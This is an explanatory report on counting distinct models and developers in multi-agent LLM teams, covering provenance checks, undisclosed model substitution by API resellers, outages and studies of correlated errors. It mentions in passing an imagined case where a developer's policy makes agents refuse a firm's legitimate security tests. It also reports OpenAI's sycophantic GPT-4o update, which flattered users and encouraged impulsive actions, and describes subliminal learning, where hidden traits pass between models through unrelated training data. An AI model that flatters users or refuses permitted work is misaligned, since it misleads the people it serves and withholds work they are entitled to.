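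The companies had already been working together. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that Grok 4.5 was the first model SpaceX's AI business had trained with Cursor. Counting owners would not have revealed that connection at the time, and counting base models still doesn't.

How Cursor should be counted may soon change again. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on Composer 2.5, reports that Cursor is training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware and may soon stop relying on Moonshot's weights. Those models would not share a base with Kimi and would probably have more in common with Grok. Researchers therefore have to record the developer for each model rather than for each brand.

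### Combining ownership and ancestry

Suppose a team has four roles and four models, A, B, C and D. One company owns A and B and trained each from scratch. A second company made C and a third made D, both by fine-tuning the same open weights, which are published for anyone to use.

| Rule | Groups | Count | Count divided by roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | A / B / C / D | 4 | 1.00 |
| Owner | A, B / C / D | 3 | 0.75 |
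| Base model | A / B / C, D | 3 | 0.75 |
| Either link | A, B / C, D | 2 | 0.50 |

Counting by owner and counting by base model both give three groups, but each count leaves out a link that the other includes. When both kinds of link are considered, only two groups have no known connection to each other.

Merging models that have any kind of link can put unrelated models in the same group, even though it seems cautious. Suppose A and B have the same owner, C and D share weights, and the owner of A and B buys the company that made C. All four models then end up in one group, although A and D share neither an owner nor weights. Grok 4.5, Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 form a real chain of this kind, because SpaceX owns the first two and the last two share a base.

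Counting linked pairs avoids the problem. Four models make six pairs. Before the purchase, two of the six pairs are linked (A with B, and C with D). Afterwards four are, because C is now also linked to A and B. This describes the change better than a fall from two groups to one.

### Relationships that the records don't show

These rules all work only if someone has disclosed where the models came from. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a pair of models whose origins may not have been fully disclosed.

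They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and worked out how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. Each question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. (This is not the error correlation defined earlier, which depends on how often both models are wrong and ignores which wrong answers they give.)

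Meta's Llama 3.2 90B vision model and its text-only relative, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed 97% of the time, as one would expect if Meta built the vision model on the text model. A careful rule would count them as one model despite their different names. A count of developers already counts them once, because Meta developed both.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed even more closely, on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Both were wrong on roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Any rule based on public records would count them as two models from two developers, but on these questions the second model would have been almost no use as a check on the first.

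The agreement alone isn't enough to identify its cause. The models might share an undisclosed base, or the leaderboard might contain a mistake, such as listing one model's answers under two names. Either way, there is good reason to ask the developers before putting both models on a panel.

Some provenance tests could help a developer who suspects that another company has used its model. *Stemma* (2026) counts two models as related if they are identical or if one derives from the other. Its test needs only text from the suspected model, but it also needs the source model's next-token scores, the numbers the model uses to pick each word. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the random order of a model's training examples. Later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones, so a derived model should show traces of that order, and an independent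 model should not. A customer choosing between two closed models has neither the scores nor the training order, so they cannot run either test.

### Checking which model actually ran

A configuration can also correctly list the planned models but not the ones that actually ran. A router may pick a different model for each request. A fallback model may take over during an outage, as in Counsel's sample configuration, where Claude replaces Gemini. A host may run a different model from the one it advertises and charges for without disclosing it, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution.

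Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested whether three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to commercial models, supplied the models requested. They requested eight models from each service and used a fingerprinting tool to find which known model the answers most resembled. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the requested model.

In seven of the 11 mismatches, the closest match came from the same developer as the recorded model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the matches are right, the recorded model was wrong in all 11 cases but the recorded developer was wrong in only four.

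In a controlled trial, the tool wrongly flagged honest services only 3% of the time, far too rarely to explain 11 mismatches in 24. But it may have named the wrong substitute in some cases. Two services' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done much worse. A match also didn't guarantee normal performance. The Gemini 2.5 Flash sold by all three services matched the real one but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, against 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

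Shadow APIs are an extreme case, but more ordinary intermediaries have similar problems. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which give customers access to many developers' models through one account. Nine offered GPT-5. Their classifier attributed 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own service to GPT-5. The share ranged from 13% to 97% across the nine gateways and was at least 89% for five of them. So some gateways seem to deliver the model they advertise, but customers can't assume that any given gateway does.

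A host that replaces only some of the answers is harder to detect. API-TAIL's method runs the claimed model locally and measures how unlikely each of the host's answers is under that model. Honest hosts use different settings for randomness and repetition, so the method first adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still outliers. On 26 endpoints believed to be honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%, and 200 requests cost less than 16 cents.

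However, the method requires the claimed model's weights, which rules out Claude and GPT-5. It can also miss partial substitutions. When the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B from Alibaba's own platform and the requests used default settings, the method never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

Other audits can be too sensitive for counting models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which asks a service for random numbers or strings and needs no access to the model's weights. Models' answers are not truly random, and each model is biased in its own way, so the answers serve as a fingerprint. In a live test, IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model, because the hosts differed in quantisation and low-level software. This is useful for a customer who wants exactly the advertised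 service, but anyone who used the results to count models would count one model on several hosts as several models.

### What a counting rule should state

Anyone who publishes a diversity score should say:

- whether different releases, sizes, compressed copies, fine-tunes and distilled students count as separate models
- which company counts as the developer of a fine-tune
- whether common ownership merges two developers, and as of what date
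- whether the score describes the planned models or the ones that answered, and how anyone checked
- what happens when a model's origin is unknown.

For estimating shared failures, a sensible default is to count a compressed copy and its original as one model, and to credit a fine-tuned model to the developer of its base model. The six-role team would then have five models and two developers, Alibaba and Moonshot. Ownership is better recorded separately, since a sale can change it without changing any of the models.

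When a model's origin is unknown, it is more honest to give a range, with one count treating the model as unrelated to the others and the other treating it as a relative of one of them. On the day Composer 2 came out, a panel of Kimi K2.5, Composer 2 and a Claude model would have had two or three developers. The count became two once Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5.

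## Which shared failures could a second model or a second developer prevent?

A second model helps only if it isn't affected by whatever made the first one fail. Some causes affect a single run, as when an unlucky random choice of words leads one agent into an error. Some are in a model's weights and affect every copy of that model. Others affect every model from one developer, and a few affect models across the whole field.

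A different model from the same developer can avoid faults in the first model's weights, but not faults that come from the developer. A model from another developer can avoid both kinds. Neither can avoid faults whose cause the whole field shares. Kim and colleagues describe a related "component-sharing hypothesis", that models with the same components are more likely to have correlated outputs.

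### An example with invented numbers

Suppose every agent fails on 10% of tasks. For simplicity, each failure has one cause, and causes that the agents don't share occur independently.

| Where the cause lies | Share of tasks | Which agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 3% | One agent |
| Model | 4% | Every agent on that model |
| Developer | 2% | Every agent on that developer's models |
| Field | 1% | Every agent |

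Three copies of one model share the failures that come from their model, developer and field, which make up 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 of the 10 points, so all three fail together on about 7% of tasks. Independent failures in all three runs at once add only 0.03³, or about 0.003%. Three models from one developer share 3 points and fail independently on the other 7, so all three fail on about 3% + 0.07³ = 3.03% of tasks. For three models from different developers, the figure is 1% + 0.09³ = 1.07%. If all the failures were independent, it would be 0.1³ = 0.1%.

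| Three agents | All three fail | At least two fail |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Three models, one developer | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Three models, three developers | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Fully independent | 0.1% | 2.8% |

The middle column applies to a judge that picks one answer, and the last column applies to a majority vote. Diversity helps the judge much more than the vote. Even with three developers, all three agents fail together about eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. This is due to a field-wide cause that accounts for only a tenth of each agent's failures.

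Now suppose the team has two copies of one model and a third agent from a second developer. All three fail together on only about 1% + 6% × 9% = 1.5% of tasks, so the team gets most of the benefit of having three developers. But a majority vote is wrong on about 7.6% of tasks, slightly more than with three identical copies. The two copies outvote the third agent whenever they share a failure, and on other tasks the third agent is more likely than a third copy would be to fail alongside one of them.

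Whether a second model or a second developer helps more also depends on the numbers assumed in the example. If the model accounted for 2 points and the developer for 4, three models from one developer would all fail on 5% of tasks instead of 3%, and the other rows would stay the same. A second developer would then prevent many more shared failures than a second model. Real failures aren't labeled by cause, but there is some evidence about the causes at each level.

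### Causes within one model

Every copy of a model fails to recognise the same things. In their guidance for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues illustrate monoculture collapse with an imagined fraud-detection system. Its five agents, which monitor transactions, analyse patterns, score risks, check compliance and generate alerts, all run on fine-tuned variants of one base model. Fraudsters discover wording that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate. The fraud continues until human auditors find it.

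The guidance distinguishes this from conformity bias, in which agents talk one another into a mistake. The fraud agents would fail even if they never exchanged a message, because the failure comes from the choice of their models, so telling them to argue more would help little. An agent on a different base model might have noticed the fraud, although the other four could still have outvoted it.

A developer can also introduce a fault into a model that was working well. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

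OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added a reward signal (a score that steers training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

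If a planner and its reviewer had both run on the updated version of GPT-4o, the reviewer would probably have been too willing to approve the plan. A system that called a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o would not have received the update. A reviewer on any unaffected model, including another OpenAI model, would have avoided the problem. But the missing test was a gap in OpenAI's review process, so if OpenAI had added the same reward signal to several models at once, the fault could have gone undetected in all of them. In that case, only a second developer would have helped.

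A hidden trait may also pass from one model to another. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait by training on text that has nothing to do with that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Experimenters instruct the teacher to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune the student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats much more often than before. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

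*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when student and teacher derive from the same model. That is a reason to count two fine-tunes of one base as a single model, since they could share a trait that nobody would find by reading their training data. Using a different base doesn't fully prevent this, because the effect can also occur between unrelated models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

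This may not matter much in practice. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights, and it disappeared when training adjusted all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so up to 50.4% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but never more than 13.1% when the test had no system prompt. There was no effect with Llama 3.1.

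Subliminal learning also requires one model to train on another's output. Agents that only exchange messages during a task don't change each other's weights, so putting two models on the same team doesn't expose either one to subliminal learning.

### Causes within one developer

A developer can reuse training data, reward signals and tests across its models, along with any mistakes in them. OpenAI, for example, rewards answers partly for following its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. If a passage is badly worded, every model that OpenAI trains to follow it could learn the same bad habit. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to make more similar mistakes, though that alone doesn't show which part of training is responsible.

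Company policy is a more direct cause, because it determines which requests a developer's models refuse. Suppose a security firm runs its planner, coder and reviewer on three models from one developer, and the developer decides that its models should no longer write code that exploits software flaws. All three agents might then refuse to help with the firm's legitimate tests. A model from another developer with a different policy might still help.

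A developer can also withdraw all its models from a customer at once. If it suspends the customer's account, rightly or by mistake, the customer loses access to every model it was using from that developer. A court order or a government ban could cut off many customers at the same time. Developers warn investors about such risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's filing to go public also lists the Pentagon among its risks. If a government barred its contractors from using Anthropic's products, a contractor whose agents ran on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 would lose both.

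(For account suspensions, the relevant company may be the host. A customer who gets Claude and GPT models through a single AWS account has two developers but only one account to lose.)

Faults in a developer's servers can make several models worse without taking them offline. InfoQ (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped at Anthropic in August and September 2025:

- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour.
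- A misconfigured set of servers corrupted some of the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and of Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

For four days, the same misconfiguration could have made both an Opus 4.1 writer and a Sonnet 4 reviewer produce corrupted text, although the weights of both models were fine. Anthropic runs Claude on several types of hardware, and the bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms. Running the second Claude model on another host might therefore have helped, even without changing developers.

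Complete outages can also affect several models from one developer. On 3 September 2026, Anthropic reported errors in Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 at the same time, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. A system that switched from one of these models to another would have gained little. Switching to another developer's model should have been safer, but two of Anthropic's competitors also had outages that morning.

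### Causes across the field

Reid and colleagues list three things that different developers' models have in common: most use the transformer architecture; many train on the same collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl; and developers use similar methods to shape their behaviour, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a false claim appears on enough web pages, models from every developer may learn it.

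Developers also train on text that other models wrote, either deliberately, as in distillation, or because it is in the web data they collect. One model's mistake can therefore end up in a competitor's model. OpenAI says that the example answers it uses for fine-tuning come from people or from "existing models", so the examples that teach a model how to behave may also carry over an older model's errors.

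Researchers worried about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers use the same model, well before companies began to build teams of LLMs. In hiring, one model's quirk could shut an applicant out of every job. Kim and colleagues tested whether a variety of models would prevent this by simulating a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used an LLM drawn at random from a set that covered five developers, around 20% got none.

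Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, and firms that agree about a poor match aren't making an error. Some firms will also have drawn the same model, so the result overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common. It still shows that a market with many models can behave a lot like a market with few. Kim and colleagues conclude that using several models is "not a panacea".

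Developers can also depend on the same network company. On 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about 20% of websites, took ChatGPT offline. Claude reportedly had problems too (SiliconANGLE, *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline*, 2025).

In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Prince (2025), traces the failure to a change in database permissions. The change caused a routine query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect bots. Cloudflare's systems then sent the file to every machine on its network, where it exceeded the traffic-handling software's size limit and caused that software to fail. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

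This is the clearest recent case of one fault affecting two AI developers, and it had nothing to do with AI. A company whose staff used Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both. (SiliconANGLE names the two services but not their APIs, the interfaces through which other software calls the models, so multi-agent systems may have escaped.)

The outages of 3 September 2026 involved more developers, but their cause is less certain. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down together. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from ITPro, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

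| Developer | Start | Reported fix | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 | 9:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | 6:30 | 10:05 | Outage at its Memphis data centre |
| OpenAI | 7:43 | 9:15 | Routing error |

Anthropic and SpaceXAI may well have had the same problem. Their outages began seven minutes apart, and in May Anthropic had announced an agreement to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic did not name any outside supplier as the source of its trouble, and neither company has confirmed a link.

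OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour later and had a different stated cause. ITPro mentions speculation that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. If so, the backup failed because too many people had chosen the same one. The timing may also have been a coincidence. During the Cloudflare outage, Cloudflare's own status page went down too, which made some engineers suspect an attack, but the page ran entirely outside Cloudflare's network and Prince says the timing was pure chance.

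Whatever the cause, a system that relied on Claude and Grok might have had no working model for much of that morning, even though its models came from two developers. Gemini might have been a better second choice. Some users reported problems with it, but Google acknowledged no incident, according to CircleID. The reports on OpenAI mention ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex but not its API, so a system that called GPT models through the API may also have kept working.

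Counting developers or the companies that customers pay would not have revealed the connection between Anthropic and SpaceX. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that companies should look beyond their AI suppliers to the infrastructure those suppliers use. That's sensible advice, but customers can follow it only if developers disclose where their models run.

### The case for each count

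One argument for counting developers is that a team whose models come from three developers must have at least three models, so the count gives some information about both developers and models. Counting developers also accounts for suspensions, bans and many outages, which a second model from the same developer does not prevent.

Counting models makes the most sense if most shared failures come from a model's own weights, as in the invented example. A second model from the same developer then provides most of the benefit with much less trouble, because the customer already has an account and a contract, and no new company sees its data. A hospital or law firm might reasonably decide that sending confidential records to another developer is riskier than a blind spot that two Claude models might share. Getting both developers' models through one host may ease that concern, but then both depend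 on the host.

A second developer makes a system more reliable only if the system is designed to keep running when either developer's service is down. Suppose that each service is down 1% of the time, independently of the other. A pipeline that needs both a Claude writer and a GPT reviewer stops whenever either service is down, which is about 2% of the time, or twice as often as a pipeline with one developer. If either model can take over the other's role, the pipeline stops only when both services are down, which is 0.01% of the time. While one model does both jobs, however, the work does not get an independent review.

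Reid and colleagues' guidance is closer to counting models than to counting developers. They consider the risk of monoculture collapse highest when all the agents run on the same base model. They suggest checking for that, and also asking whether different base models have similar known weaknesses, whether the agents' fine-tuning data and goals are alike, and whether their prompts push them towards the same answers. None of these questions is about who trained the models.

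According to the guidance, a single model has practical advantages, but if a government or multinational company standardises on one to make control and testing easier, a flaw in that model can become a weakness everywhere at once.

For the fraud-detection system, the guidance recommends giving all five agents the same test transactions, including new kinds of fraud, and checking whether they miss the same ones. This is better evidence of a shared blind spot than any count of models or developers, because it examines the agents' actual mistakes. It would not show that one suspended account could stop all five agents. Finding that risk requires listing the companies the system depends on.

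## Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

Two models from different developers usually share fewer mistakes than two from the same developer, but in most studies the difference is small, and both kinds of pair share far more mistakes than would be expected by chance. Using two different models instead of two copies of one seems to matter more than using different developers.

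### Agreement across hundreds of models

Kim and colleagues ran the largest test. They analysed the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 open models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where people share models. On both leaderboards, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They also had 20 models from five developers rate, from 1 to 10, how well résumés matched job descriptions. People rated 450 of these pairs, and a model's error was the difference between its rating and theirs.

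They then ran a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement when the others stay the same.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Measure | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer | Correlation of errors |
| Typical pair | 42% | 60% | 0.65 |
| Expected by chance | 12.7% | 33% | 0 |
| Added by sharing a company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points | 0.02 (not significant) |
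| Added by sharing an architecture | 7.6 points | Not tested | Not tested |

The chance rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options instead of four. Every pair of models on that leaderboard exceeded the chance rate, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than chance predicts, though, because the chance rate assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting, and test writers try to include at least one that isn't obviously wrong. Two students who had never met would also choose the same wrong option more often than chance predicts. Comparing one kind of model pair with another is more informative.

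On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy with neither a company nor an architecture in common gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both got wrong. Sharing both would raise that to about 54%. On Helm, sharing a company raised agreement only from about 60% to 62%. Many developers on Helm don't disclose their architectures, so the regression could not separate the effect of company from that of architecture, and even this 2.2-point increase may be partly due to architecture. The effect on Hugging Face may be larger partly because individuals who fine-tune other people's models count as companies there. The sample includes up to five models from each of them, and one person's fine-tunes are likely to be unusually similar.

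Accuracy mattered more than the developer on Helm. When both models in a pair were wrong, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.6 percentage points more often than two average models did. This was about six times the effect of sharing a developer. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5.0 points, slightly less than sharing a developer did. So when both are wrong, two strong models from rival developers may agree more often than two mediocre models from one developer. This makes it harder to build a team whose members make different mistakes, since designers normally want strong models.

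*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found something similar among LLMs that judge other models' work. The average error correlation in the main group of ten judges was 0.21. It was higher among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different developers.

There is a less worrying explanation for at least part of this agreement. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on questions where one wrong answer is especially plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that better models may choose them more often. Sometimes the answer key may also be wrong, in which case two models that answer correctly are counted as making the same error.

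The estimates are also less certain than they look. The regression appears to treat all 60,726 pairs on Hugging Face as independent observations, but each model belongs to 348 of them, so one unusual model affects hundreds of data points. The characteristics in the regression also explain only 34% to 61% of the variation between pairs. Knowing that two models have different developers therefore doesn't help much in predicting how similar their mistakes are, as with Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3.

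### Pairs within a family and across families

Three studies from 2026 report separate error correlations for pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine developers on a set of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions and on a harder set, MMLU-Pro. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, used 21 LLM judges to check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver".

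The last two columns of the table apply each correlation to the earlier example of two models that each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4.

| Study | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both wrong, same family | Both wrong, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed set | 0.53 | 0.46 | 12.4 | 11.3 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
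| Bugaud | 0.67 | 0.53 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.34 | 12.5 | 9.4 |

All four comparisons favour different families, but "family" means something different in each study.

Chen comes closest to testing whether the developer matters. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied more than one model, and each supplied three, so the same-family average comes from only nine of the 105 pairs. Each of the nine contains two different models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the mixed set, choosing the second model from a different developer would prevent about one in twelve joint errors. On MMLU-Pro the benefit almost disappears, and with only 200 questions the remaining difference could be due to chance.

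The design may understate the effect of the developer. Each of the three companies supplied one frontier, one mid-priced and one cheap model, so no same-family pair shares a price tier, while about a third of the cross-family pairs do. Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size share more errors, which would raise the average number of shared errors in cross-family pairs.

Bugaud's study groups models into families by architecture, so Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as different families even though Alibaba developed both. As a result, ten pairs with the same developer are counted as cross-family. Of the 15 same-family pairs, ten come from five versions of Qwen2.5, three of which are fine-tunes of a single 7-billion-parameter model. Another pair is one Molmo model with and without a specially written prompt. Grouping the models by their errors alone partly reproduced the families. Models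 in the same family therefore do tend to make similar errors, but this reflects shared architecture and near-copies more than shared developers.

The 21 judges in SynthAVE are seven models, each from a different developer and each run under three prompts. A same-family pair is one model under two prompts, so no pair consists of two different models from the same developer. The drop from 0.53 to 0.34 therefore combines the effects of changing the model and changing the developer, and the design can't separate them.

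The way Scarinci and colleagues decided which answers were correct could also hide some of the shared errors that the correlation should detect. They accepted a label without human review if most of the judges agreed with the software that had generated it, which happened for about 89% of the products. If most judges made the same mistake as that software, the mistake was recorded as the correct answer. The problem is probably small, because an audit of 400 accepted labels found that only 3% were wrong.

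Two other experiments show that model family can be an unreliable guide to whether a particular pair of models will make different mistakes. In one, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared judges from Google's Gemma family and Alibaba's Qwen family in a fact-checking system. The researchers expected the Gemma judge to make different mistakes from the Qwen judges. Instead, its mistakes overlapped most with those of the larger Qwen judge, and the two Qwen judges' mistakes overlapped less. Pairing the larger Qwen judge with the smaller one would therefore have given more variety than pairing it with the Gemma judge.

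*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) had models supply starting guesses for the coefficients of statistical models. The errors of two Gemini models had a correlation of 0.986 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.7's errors had correlations of 0.957 and 0.970 with theirs. The two Gemini models' errors were the most correlated, as one would expect if the developer mattered, but the margins of error overlap and all three correlations are close to 1. On this task, a second model from either company would provide little independent check on the first.

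### Estimating quantities

The clearest comparison between asking one model repeatedly and asking different models uses Fermi problems, which are questions about quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the attendees of a conference drank. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 of these problems from 15 open models. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1 and one ten times too low has an error of −1.

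They split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = *μ* + *c* + *u*

Here *μ* is the model's average error over all the problems, *c* is its additional habitual error on this problem, and *u* is the random variation in one answer. If a model tends to put the coffee figure 100 times too high, asking it again gives a slightly different *u* but the same *c*. With *A* as the variance of *c* across problems and *B* as the average variance of *u*, the correlation between two answers from the same model is

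*A* / (*A* + *B*)

The median across the 15 models was 0.906. Nearly all of the variation in a model's errors came from tendencies that a second copy of the same model would share.

Two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, which is still high but much lower than for two answers from the same model. The drop appeared again on 500 problems from student science competitions, where the correlation was 0.887 for the same model and 0.557 for different models.

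All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at around two million. But this shared tendency explained only a median of 17% of the variance in their habitual errors. Mistakes in the answer key don't explain much either. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 problems where the models agreed with one another but not with the key, and removing them hardly changed the results. They don't claim to know what causes the rest of the shared errors, which could be similar training text or something about the problems.

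Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested whether model family mattered, averaging each model's many answers to a problem before comparing models. The correlation was 0.833 within families and 0.825 across them, a difference that chance could easily produce. But a few problems with extremely large or small answers inflate both figures. When the influence of those problems was limited, the overall average correlation fell from 0.83 to between 0.64 and 0.67. The extreme problems could be masking a modest family effect.

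Models of the same generation had somewhat more similar errors (0.871 against 0.824). If "generation" means one release in several sizes, such as Qwen2.5, this is a reason to count different sizes of a release as one model before doing the same for successive releases. API-TAIL's evidence supported the opposite, but it concerned how similarly models write, not how similar their mistakes are.

All these models were open and fairly small (3 to 72 billion parameters), and ran with extended reasoning switched off. The best commercial models may behave differently.

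### Forecasting events

A forecasting study found a higher correlation between the errors of models from different developers, but the result is easy to misread. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events taken from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The three pairwise correlations were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

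Spiro concludes that the models are in effect "a single oracle with noise". But two models' errors on the same question both include the outcome, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated.

Suppose that two people know nothing about the events and each picks a random probability between 0 and 1 for every question. Half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. Only the outcomes are common to both errors, so the correlation between the errors is

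0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

That is almost the same as the figure for the three models. The models were not guessing at random, and all three beat a forecaster who always says 50%. But a correlation of 0.77 on this measure can't show that they shared a source of error. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. The comparison is fair only if that research calculated errors the same way on similar questions.

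All three models overestimated how likely events were, by an average of 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. This is better evidence of a shared fault, and averaging the three forecasts would not remove the shared bias. But the experiment included only one model from each developer, so it can't show whether a second Claude model would have been any worse than GPT-4o as a check on Claude's forecasts.

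### Why the figures can't be ranked

The studies measure different things, so ranking their numbers doesn't show that models are more alike in forecasting than in mathematics. Kim and colleagues' leaderboard figures, unlike Chen's, are not error correlations. Two models could give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong and still make a good team, if they are rarely wrong on the same question.

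The same data can give very different correlations depending on the formula. On 330 mathematics problems answered by 67 models, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 with the ordinary formula for right and wrong answers, and 0.78 with a tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a continuous scale of ability lies behind each right or wrong answer.

The ordinary formula also depends on how accurate the models are. If one model gets 8% of questions wrong and another gets 30% wrong, their error correlation can't exceed 0.45, even if the weaker model repeats all the stronger model's mistakes. A low correlation between a strong and a weak model may therefore reflect only the difference in their accuracy.

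*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek the same ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. The average correlation between two models' rates of false positives was 0.91. This seems to compare rates for the ten questions, each averaged over the 300 systems, and averaging usually raises correlations by removing random variation. The models tended to get the same kinds of question wrong, but the correlation doesn't measure how often they were wrong about the same writing systems.

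Models can also make the same mistakes because of a test's format. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of multiple-choice questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the question. Two models that both tend to guess "C" will share errors even if they haven't learned the same false information. Most of the effect came from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably doesn't explain much of what Kim and colleagues found among hundreds of models, but it could distort a study that uses only a few weak models.

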